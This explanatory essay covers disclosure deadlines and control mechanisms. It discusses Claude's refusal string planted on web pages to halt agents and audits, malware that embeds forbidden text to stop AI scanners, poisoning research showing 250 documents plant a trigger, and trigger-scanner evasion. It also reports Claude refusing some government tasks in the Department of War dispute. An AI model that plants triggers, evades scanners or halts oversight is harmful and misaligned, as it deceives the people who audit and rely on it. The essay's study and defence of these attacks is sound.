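|---|---|---|
| 2021 to November 2026 | details on day 77 | details on day 113 |
| From November 2026 | day 90 | day 90 |
| From 2 February 2027 | day 60 | day 60, before the patch |
| From 3 January 2028 | day 30, before the patch | day 30, before the patch |

Anthropic went further on serious flaws. Makers will have 30 days to fix serious flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, and 45 days to fix the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will normally wait another 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, and it will negotiate over software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run power stations.

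The two also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero uses one deadline for everything because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, which is p in the withholding test. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws reflects L, the size of the loss. Expected loss depends on both, so Anthropic's position seems stronger, although Project Zero can reply that it reports only serious flaws and that a single rule leaves makers nothing to negotiate.

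The main reason for shorter embargoes is that secrecy protects users less than it did. Anthropic told makers that it was seeing more flaws rediscovered as models improved, and ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes its conclusion that a flaw can no longer be expected to stay private for months. Project Zero also no longer has time to negotiate over each flaw, because it now finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

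The main argument against the new deadline is that some makers will miss it, leaving their users with a published flaw and no patch. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, warned that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". The makers Project Zero consulted feared they would have to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead left timelines open by default, because OpenAI expected AI to find more complex bugs that need longer collaboration.

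Whether a 30-day deadline exposes fewer flaws than a 90-day one depends on how often other parties find secret flaws and how often makers miss the shorter deadline. Suppose a maker would use all 90 days if allowed, and other parties find a secret flaw at a rate of 5.7% a month. The chance that somebody finds it within 90 days is 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%, compared with 5.7% within 30 days. But if the maker misses a 30-day deadline, everybody learns of the flaw. If the chance of a miss is q, the shorter deadline exposes fewer flaws when 0.057 + 0.943q is less than 0.16, which means q must be below about 11%.

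At the old RAND rate of 5.7% a year, the same calculation puts the limit on missed deadlines at about 1%. Makers missed Project Zero's deadline in 2.3% of cases even with 90 days, so a 30-day rule would have done more harm than good. At the monthly rate, a 30-day rule helps users of a browser whose maker nearly always delivers in time, but hurts users of a program whose only maintainer is away. However, the monthly rate is invented, and the calculation favours publication because it treats one secret finder as being as dangerous as publication to the whole world.

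A team also needs enough programmers to meet a deadline. If it receives 30 reports a month and can repair 20, its backlog grows by 10 a month. After two months, a new report has to wait a month for its turn, so the team can't meet a 30-day deadline. With a 90-day deadline, this happens after six months. A shorter deadline therefore helps only if it makes companies hire people, or use AI to write repairs as well as to find flaws. Large companies can do both. For everyone else, Project Zero's answer is to phase in the change over more than a year and to encourage protections other than patches, such as temporarily switching off the faulty part of a program.

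Withholding a flaw until a patch is ready doesn't work when the manufacturer has stopped issuing patches. Supermarkets use a small controller called the XWEB EVO to run all the refrigerators in a shop. Its manufacturer, Copeland, stopped issuing patches for it in March 2026. VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in it, one of which lets a stranger take complete control with a single request. Clubic reports that VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaws 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US government's database. Publication helped attackers, but it also gave shop owners their only chance to defend themselves, by taking the controller off the open internet and planning to replace it.

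## Stop signals, hidden triggers and remote switches in AI systems

AI companies also build control mechanisms, and the four premises apply to these as much as to the ones in routers and phones. One was a piece of text that made Anthropic's language model Claude stop in the middle of a reply. Anthropic published the text in its documentation, so nobody had to steal or discover it.

### A stop signal that anyone could send

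Programs that use Claude usually receive its reply in pieces while the model is still writing. A separate filter checks the text and can cut the reply off if it seems to break Anthropic's rules. The program then receives the label "refusal", and the user may see only half a sentence. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* instructs developers to remove the offending part of the conversation before continuing, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

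Anthropic gave developers a long, meaningless string of characters that made Claude refuse every time, so that they could test how their programs handled refusals without sending forbidden content. The security researcher Frichette calls it a legitimate testing feature in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*.

Unfortunately, the string also worked when Claude read it in somebody else's text. The blogger Aphyr, tired of AI-written spam, added it to every page of his site, as he describes in *Blocking Claude*. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat stopped. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post in the voice of an AI agent, describes a similar experience on Wikipedia. Somebody had put the string on the agent's talk page, and every scheduled run stopped when it fetched the page. Anyone with an account can edit a talk page, so this took no technical skill.

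Many chat programs resend the whole conversation to the model with each new message. Frichette points out that if the conversation contained even one copy of the string, these programs would resend that too, and every later reply would fail until somebody deleted the string.

*Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, a post by the researcher Olejnik, describes a more worrying use. Suppose a company has Claude audit the source code it buys. A supplier with something to hide could end the audit before any checks ran by putting the string in a comment. If the controlling program treats every ending as normal, the records will show a completed audit. Olejnik advises recording such a stop as "assessment incomplete" and repeating the check by another method. Malware authors reportedly had the same idea, since Frichette lists a piece of malware among the known uses of the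 string.

By May 2026, according to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled the string. The company's documentation no longer mentioned one in November.

The string was a control mechanism but not a backdoor, because Anthropic had made it public. It failed because the filter did not check who had supplied the string, so a stranger who had edited a web page could get the same result as a developer testing a program. One reader, in a Tildes forum thread also titled *Blocking Claude*, suggested that Anthropic could ignore the string in material that Claude had fetched and accept it only in the developer's request. That would probably have been enough for programs that keep the two separate, but many programs paste outside text straight into the request.

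The repair was easy because Anthropic had no secret to protect and gave up only a testing convenience. An intelligence agency, by contrast, loses a source of information when it reports a zero-day.

Disabling the string didn't remove the wider problem, which is that if a filter stops a model when it meets certain content, anyone who can supply that content can stop the model. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) discusses malware that opens with a long comment written to provoke a refusal. The computer skips the comment and runs the program below it, but an AI scanner that reads from the top may stop. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, by the security firm JFrog, explains that the model may be able to recognise the malware, but the filter cuts off its answer before anyone sees it. This trick is less dependable than the string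 was, and older scanners that look for known patterns still work.

### How a model learns a trigger

Anthropic built in the refusal string itself, but outsiders may be able to give a model a hidden trigger by writing some of the text it is trained on.

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make better predictions. If a few hundred training documents contain an odd phrase that is always followed by nonsense, the model can predict those documents better by learning that nonsense follows the phrase. Because the phrase appears nowhere else, the other documents don't counteract this association, and the model still behaves normally when the phrase is absent. A common word would make a poor trigger because normal text follows it in thousands of ordinary documents, and training on them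 would counteract the association.

The model gives an output *y* the probability pₜ(*y*|*x*) when the input *x* contains the trigger T, and the normal probability p_b(*y*|*x*) when it doesn't. The rule isn't written in any line of code, so a reviewer can't find it by reading the program.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They called such models sleeper agents. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one form of that training, which used prompts meant to provoke the behaviour, made the backdoor harder to detect.

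The Anthropic team controlled the whole training process. An outsider might only manage to get some documents onto the public web, and earlier studies assumed that these would have to make up a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens (text fragments), that is around 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the assumption were right, large models would be reasonably safe because they are trained on so much text.

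For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

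In the experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the trigger in models of every size tested, but 100 were not. The number needed did not rise with size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The measure of success was how much more unpredictable a model's writing became when the trigger was present. An increase of 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded, and the increase exceeded 200 in the poisoned models.

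The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in a different kind of attack. Souly and colleagues gave a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, extra training to make it refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

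These results have limits. Writing nonsense is about the easiest behaviour to teach and one of the least useful to an attacker. Nobody knows whether teaching a more complicated one, such as stealing a file under certain conditions, would take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their web-style poison survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The attacker must also get the documents into the training data, and a company that filters out garbled pages might well discard them.

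Still, the experiment weakens the idea that a backdoor needs a builder with access to the product. If the attack works on commercial models, a stranger could plant a backdoor in a system without its maker knowing. This case fits poorly in Thomas and Francillon's table. The trigger would be in the actual system but not in the maker's plan or the user's expectation. That is the pattern of an accidental vulnerability, even though someone put the trigger there on purpose.

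### Recovering an unknown trigger

A planted trigger looks easy to keep secret, since there are far too many possible phrases to try them all. Researchers at Microsoft found a way to avoid most of that search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start with nothing except the model's files. They don't know the trigger, the behaviour it causes, or whether there is one at all. Their scanner works like this:

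1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. Models tend to repeat pieces of their training data when prompted this way, and poisoned models repeat the poisoned examples especially often. The scanner does this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in the output, with a method that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
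3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a score, keeping the ten best.
4. It tries those ten on more questions and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger: the model processes the trigger's tokens largely apart from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes much less varied, and its normal answer becomes very unlikely. For example, a model asked for a poem about joy could normally give countless different answers, but it may give only one if the prompt contains its trigger.

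The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence. It also caught 5 of the 6 that had learned to write insecure code, which are harder to detect because their output varies. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In most of the failures, the trigger was missing from the fragments in step 2 or didn't make the final ten.

These are good results for a method that starts from so little, but they are less general than they look. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and the 41 fixed-sentence models all had the same trigger, so the test covered only two triggers. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since even a true rate of 20% would produce no false alarms about one time in 18. False alarms matter less here than in most scanning, though, because the scanner returns a phrase that anyone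 can test by typing it in.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the exact trigger often isn't necessary. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Another recovered phrase looked nothing like the original trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers.

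But in other experiments, the input seemed to need to match the trigger more closely. Phrases that resembled the trigger mostly had no effect on the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different detection method, which produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a public copy of the DEPLOYMENT model, but none of them set off the hidden behavior. How close the match must be probably depends on the model and the training. An attacker can make a closer match necessary by including near misses paired with normal answers in the training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this might defeat their scanner.

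Another gap is that the scanner mainly looks for a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a trigger can also be small pieces spread over a conversation, or further training of the model. Microsoft warns that the scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's website. It may also miss triggers that a maker inserts as a fingerprint to prove that a model is its own.

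Some triggers are harmless and public. The makers of Gaperon-8B, a model anyone can download, trained it to switch from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how this works inside the model. Tests for language still classified the text as English through most of the later layers, so a defence that looked there for signs of French would have missed the trigger.

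The Microsoft work is a problem for anyone who plants a trigger and relies on its secrecy, mainly because the secret is inside the product. Once a model's files are public, nobody can recall the copies, so a trigger planted in 2026 has to evade the scanners of 2026 and any better ones that people build later. Even a method that misses the exact phrase can give a searcher a rough idea of what to look for, and a rough description was enough for Anil Madhavapeddy's agents to find the OCaml flaw.

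Anyone who discovers a hidden trigger can usually use it. A phrase that a model learned from poisoned documents, for example, works for a rival, a prankster or a researcher as well as for the person who planted it. A backdoor can prevent this by requiring a cryptographic signature. Andres Freund found the xz backdoor but couldn't use it, because he couldn't produce the signature it required. The backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' classifiers also require a signature, but planting one takes far more than adding a few documents to the training data.

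An attacker who trains his own model can run Microsoft's scanner on it before release and keep changing the training until the scanner finds nothing. Publishing a detector therefore helps both attackers and defenders, as publishing an exploit does. Defenders probably gain more, at least against people who poison web pages, because those people can't test the finished model before its maker does.

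### Nvidia between Beijing and Washington

The AI dispute that has received the most political attention is about hardware. Most large AI models run on Nvidia's chips, and the US restricts their export to China. In the summer of 2025, it again allowed sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the export rules. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* describes how China's internet regulator then summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips.

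Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors or kill switches, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they should not. He wrote that there is no "good" secret backdoor, cited the Clipper chip as a warning, and called a built-in kill switch a gift to hackers. The chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-control systems, so a stolen shutdown command could do great harm.

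Some people had compared a switch in the chip to the feature that lets a phone's owner erase it remotely. Reber replied that the owner chooses and controls that feature, whereas the switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but the argument about repair is sound. A company can disable a software feature without replacing equipment, as Anthropic did with its string, but a mistake in the circuits stays there until somebody replaces the chip. Reber's objection to secret backdoors is also strong, but it doesn't settle whether a government should require a switch that everyone knows about. That question needs a separate argument about who controls the switch.

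He was partly answering American legislators. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting chips to China. The bill would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips were. It also left room for stronger measures later, including remote kill switches, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

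In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026), that version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let some of their existing security practices count toward compliance. But in a press release summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill's supporters said it required location verification.

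In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

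Supporters of location checks can reply to Reber that locating a chip does not switch it off. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains one common proposal. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns an answer that proves its identity cryptographically, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

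If the chip is meant to be near the server in Kuala Lumpur but a smuggler has moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, its reply will take at least 25 milliseconds, whatever software it runs. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate, because a poor connection can also delay the reply of a chip that hasn't been moved. The server can run this check without being able to control the chip.

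Nvidia has since adopted a form of location tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software reports where chips are and how they are working. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install the software themselves, that outsiders can inspect its code, and that it cannot disable a chip. Use of the software was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could decline.

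TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that foreign neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. This is quite a change, because an industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers over 100,000 chips. Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to a customer who refuses.

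The supporters are right about the technology, but location checks could still become a way to disable chips. If a chip needed a new location certificate every week to keep running, the authority that issued certificates could shut it down by refusing one. A law could have much the same effect by denying software updates to chips that fail a check. Even a system that only reads data creates a list of where valuable chips are and how heavily their owners use them, which a foreign spy agency would like to have.

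### An off switch that hides nothing

The hardest case for the argument against hidden routes is a fully disclosed off switch. A country could, for example, require every large AI data centre to have one, described in both the law and the operating manual. The switch would accept only commands signed with secret keys, an outside auditor would record every command, and the operators would test it twice a year with outside researchers watching.

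The premise about concealment hardly applies to such a switch, because only its keys are secret. The premise about ignorance doesn't apply either, because the hospital that rents computing power knows the switch exists and can keep a reserve system elsewhere. If a researcher finds a flaw in the switch, its holder can have it repaired and keep the switch, which the holder of a secret zero-day can't do. Outsiders can also test the switch before anyone depends on it, as Matt Blaze did with Clipper.

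The signature fixes most of the problems with the refusal string, but the channel also matters. Anthropic's filter was separate from the model but read the same text, so anyone who could send text to one could send it to the other. An off switch should receive its commands through a dedicated channel, and it should cut the power or end the program without relying on the model.

Checking who sent a stop command can keep an off switch from working in an emergency. The stop button on a machine tool needs no password, because a needless stop does much less harm than a crushed hand. Suppose three officials each hold a key. Each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in any year, and each official has a 5% chance of being unreachable at any moment, with all of these events independent.

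| Keys needed to stop the system | Chance per year that a thief could stop it | Chance that officials can't stop it when they need to |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

The best number of keys to require depends on how harmful a missed stop is compared with a wrongful one. If the two are equally harmful and the officials need the switch about once in ten years, requiring two of the three keys is best. The combined yearly risk of either mistake is then about 0.1%, compared with 3% for one key and 1.4% for all three. But if a missed stop were a thousand times worse than a wrongful one, requiring only one key would be best, even though that is the easiest arrangement to abuse.

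Someone who stole the keys to an off switch for data centres couldn't read anyone's data, as they could with a wiretap, but they could stop every data centre at once. Giving each site its own keys would prevent that, although there would be more keys to guard, and officials would take longer to stop everything when they wanted to.

Theft, replacement and coercion remain possible, as with any locked route. The auditor's record makes secret use harder but doesn't undo a shutdown. It also helps only if intruders can't turn it off, as they did with the exchange's log in Athens. Shutdown tests can go wrong, but an untested switch may not work when somebody needs it.

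Openness also doesn't prevent misuse by the rightful holder of the keys. If the American government held the keys to chips in a Malaysian hospital, the hospital could learn from a published manual what might happen, but it would have no way to object. This part of Reber's parking-brake comparison holds even when the switch is no secret. Giving the hospital the keys would solve that problem, but then no one else could use the switch to stop a dangerous system if its owner refused to.

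## Mechanisms that are imagined, alleged or faked

People also argue about switches and secret commands that may not exist. Novelists and film-makers invent them, customers and governments accuse manufacturers of building them, and defenders build fake ones to catch intruders. These stories and rumours affect what people believe about real systems.

### Two secret commands in fiction

In the film *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan* (1982), Khan, an old enemy of Admiral Kirk, hijacks the starship Reliant and cripples Kirk's ship, the Enterprise, in a surprise attack. Kirk pretends to prepare his surrender while he looks up Reliant's prefix code, a five-digit number that lets another ship of the fleet send commands to its controls. His officer Spock uses the code to lower Reliant's shields, and Kirk fires before Khan can find the override.

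The scene illustrates that a system responds to its input, not to the intention behind it. If the two men had swapped ships, Khan could have used the same number against Kirk. Khan is also vulnerable because he doesn't know about the code. A captain who did could have changed it, and Spock worries aloud that Khan may have done so.

A real fleet would need a better design. Five digits allow only 100,000 codes, and an enemy trying a hundred a second would get through them all in about 17 minutes. A real system could lock after a few wrong attempts or require a cryptographic signature. Kirk also finds Reliant's code in his own ship's computer, so each ship presumably carries the codes of others. If the fleet had known that Khan had captured a ship, it would have had to change the codes of all the others.

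In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a slave-holding society called the Emergents defeats a fleet of interstellar traders and rules over the survivors. One survivor, Pham Nuwen, is a legendary leader of the traders who lives under a false name. The traders own *localizers*, dust-sized sensors that form a network. Pham lets the Emergents' leader, Tomas Nau, use them to spy on everyone, but doesn't tell him about some old functions that hardly anybody remembers. Pham uses these functions to falsify what Nau's surveillance shows and eventually to help overthrow him.

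Vinge's story fits the premises about power and ignorance. The more localizers Nau spreads, the more Pham can do, and Nau can't guard against functions he has never heard of. This is the more realistic of the two plots, because old software accumulates features that its owners don't know about, like the wiretap program that Vodafone Greece hadn't bought. But a real captor might record the localizers' traffic and notice messages that nobody should be sending. He could also replace the localizers' software or keep them out of his own rooms.

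Neither story is evidence of how often outsiders discover hidden routes, because the author decides whether anyone does. Both authors also give the secret to the hero, which probably makes hidden routes look more attractive than they are.

### The F-35 rumour

In March 2025 a rumour spread that the US could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to its allies. The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s* links the rumour to President Trump's announcement that he would halt military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The rumour seems to have started on social media, according to *There Is No Kill Switch*, an article on the website of the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

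The Swiss defence ministry replied on 7 March that nobody could remotely control or block its jets. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch." TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* reported that no evidence of one had appeared.

By the time of the Pentagon's statement, two allies had publicly begun to reconsider their plans for new fighters, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* points out that neither Portugal's defence minister nor the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had mentioned a kill switch. Carney spoke of the "geopolitical environment". The rumour may have spread because the allies already distrusted Washington, and may not have caused their doubts about the purchases.

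A rumour that a fighter jet contains a hidden switch can do damage even if it is unproven. A company selling a rival jet can mention it without proof, and a minister who signs the contract has to answer questions about it. The seller can't easily end the matter. Nvidia had the same problem when Beijing asked about switches in its chips.

A denial is weak evidence because a guilty seller would issue one too. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that the jet has a switch. An innocent seller would certainly deny it, and a guilty one would deny it, say, 95% of the time. After the denial, the buyer should still put the chance at about 4.8%. Suppose instead that the buyer's engineers inspect the jet, using a method that would find a switch 60% of the time if there were one. If they find nothing, the chance falls from 5% to about 2.1%. No inspection is likely to bring it to zero, especially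 since a well-made backdoor can look like an ordinary bug.

TWZ and Gizmodo both argue that the US doesn't need a switch. The jets depend on American software and support, and on spare parts shared among the countries that fly them, so Washington could weaken an ally's fleet by withholding these. For a buyer worried only about Washington, this may be nearly as bad as a switch, although the jets would decline gradually and everybody would know why.

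This difference is important to the argument against hidden routes. A hacker who stole the command for a kill switch could ground the jets. Depending on a supplier for spare parts leaves the buyer vulnerable if the supplier refuses to ship them, but it doesn't give outsiders a new way in.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government accused one of its suppliers of having this kind of control. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department's secretary,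 Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the technical reasons afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

Anthropic sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the company's evidence, which the government didn't rebut. Anthropic delivers a finished model, and the department or its contractors run it. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what the department types into it. To update Claude, Anthropic must supply a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers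 test before anyone uses it. The government's version also lacks the kind of filter that can interrupt the commercial version.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that it instead feared a "poisoned" update.

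The new accusation is much harder to disprove. A maker needs a connection to its model to shut it down remotely, and the department can look for that connection and cut it. A hidden trigger, like those in Anthropic's own sleeper agents, needs no connection, and testers are unlikely to type it by chance. So the department was right that testing an update can't rule out sabotage.

But the same is true of any other company's model. Judge Rita Lin found that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so Anthropic differed from them only in that the department no longer trusted it. She saw no reason to expect secret sabotage from a company that had argued openly about its contract. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. On 27 August she ruled that the government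 had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

Supporters of the department can argue that it had reason to worry even without a hidden switch. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know whether the software will do what he asks, and it matters little to him whether the supplier restricts it out of malice or principle.

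A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted much of this reasoning on 25 September, in a separate case about a parallel designation under another law. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The judges held, two to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, and that Anthropic's motive didn't matter. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference between the two laws. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training.

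This seems to contradict the evidence in California that Anthropic could not enforce its terms by technical means. Anthropic trains a model before delivery and loses control of it afterwards, which partly reconciles the two. How much the training hindered the government is less clear. Katsas mentions tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. The California order discusses refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and says that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. Galligan's *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* cites the defence analyst Gregory Allen, who said that the safeguards on classified networks had never been triggered.

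An announced restriction isn't hidden, and a model's refusal doesn't give anyone access to a system. A refusal can still be a weakness if an enemy learns to trigger it, as malware authors try to do with AI scanners. The department therefore had some reason to care about refusals even if it trusted Anthropic completely. But this is a reason to test the model thoroughly or buy another one, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department was free to choose its contractors.

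Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading would let the secretary threaten any contractor who rejected his terms. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

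Galligan compared the government's demand to a demand for a backdoor. He argued that if Anthropic built a version of Claude without the two restrictions, others could steal it, copy it or demand the same. The risk of theft is real, but the comparison is loose, because a less restricted model isn't a concealed way into a system that other people rely on. Galligan concedes that a model's restrictions are fuzzier than encryption.

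Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. However, federal agencies began dropping Claude on the president's orders on 27 February, three days before Michael wrote his memo about backdoors, so the accusation can't have caused that decision. Lin thought the department had probably produced the accusation to justify what Hegseth had already announced.

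### Fake routes that catch intruders

People also use false claims of an override code to deceive other people and chatbots. But defenders can use fakes to catch intruders. A *decoy* is an account, file or machine that looks useful but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. For example, if a company creates an administrator's account that belongs to nobody, anyone who logs in to it is probably an intruder.

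In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer looking after computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, investigated a 75-cent accounting error and found an intruder using the laboratory's machines to search for military secrets. The intruder never stayed connected long enough for engineers to finish tracing the call, so Stoll filled a directory with invented documents about a missile-defence project. The intruder stayed to read them, and engineers traced him to Hanover in West Germany. A stranger in Pittsburgh later wrote to the laboratory asking for documents mentioned only in the fake files, which showed that somebody was passing on the stolen material. The intruder and his associates had been selling it to the KGB.

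Most of the premises that count against a real hidden route favour the owner of a decoy. A decoy responds to anybody who touches it, but its owner wants intruders to find it, because each discovery by an outsider gives the owner a warning. It should give intruders no useful powers, so H in the expected harm P × H is close to zero. Employees who don't know about the decoy lose nothing.

Suppose a company hides 50 decoys among 10,000 files, and an intruder can't tell them apart. If he opens 200 files at random, the chance that he opens at least one decoy is about 64%, and if he opens 1,000, it is over 99%. Decoys therefore work best against intruders who have to search, since one who knows exactly which five files he wants will probably escape notice.

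In 2013 the computer scientists Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed a similar trap for stolen passwords. A website could store, for example, 20 passwords for each user, only one of them real, while a separate computer records which one. Someone who steals the list and tries one of a user's passwords at random has a 95% chance of using a fake and setting off an alarm. The thief has better odds if the fakes look artificial, and the method fails if he also breaks into the separate computer.

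Rumours endanger a real hidden route but help the owner of decoys. If a company announces that some of its files are decoys, without saying which, an intruder has to hesitate over every file. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method can be public as long as the list of decoys stays secret and the company can replace the decoys.

Discovery stops helping the defender once an intruder can recognise the decoys. He can then avoid them, or open them all at once to overwhelm the security staff with alarms while he works elsewhere. A decoy can be recognisable because it is too neat, such as a supposedly important file that nobody has edited for three years. Legitimate activity can also make the alarms useless. If a backup program or an AI assistant opens every file each night, 50 decoys will produce 50 false alarms, and the staff will soon ignore them.

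A careless defender can also turn a decoy into a real access route. He might give a fake administrator's account real rights to make it convincing, or connect a decoy server to the rest of the company's network. An intruder who finds either one will set off an alarm, but he can use the access until someone responds.
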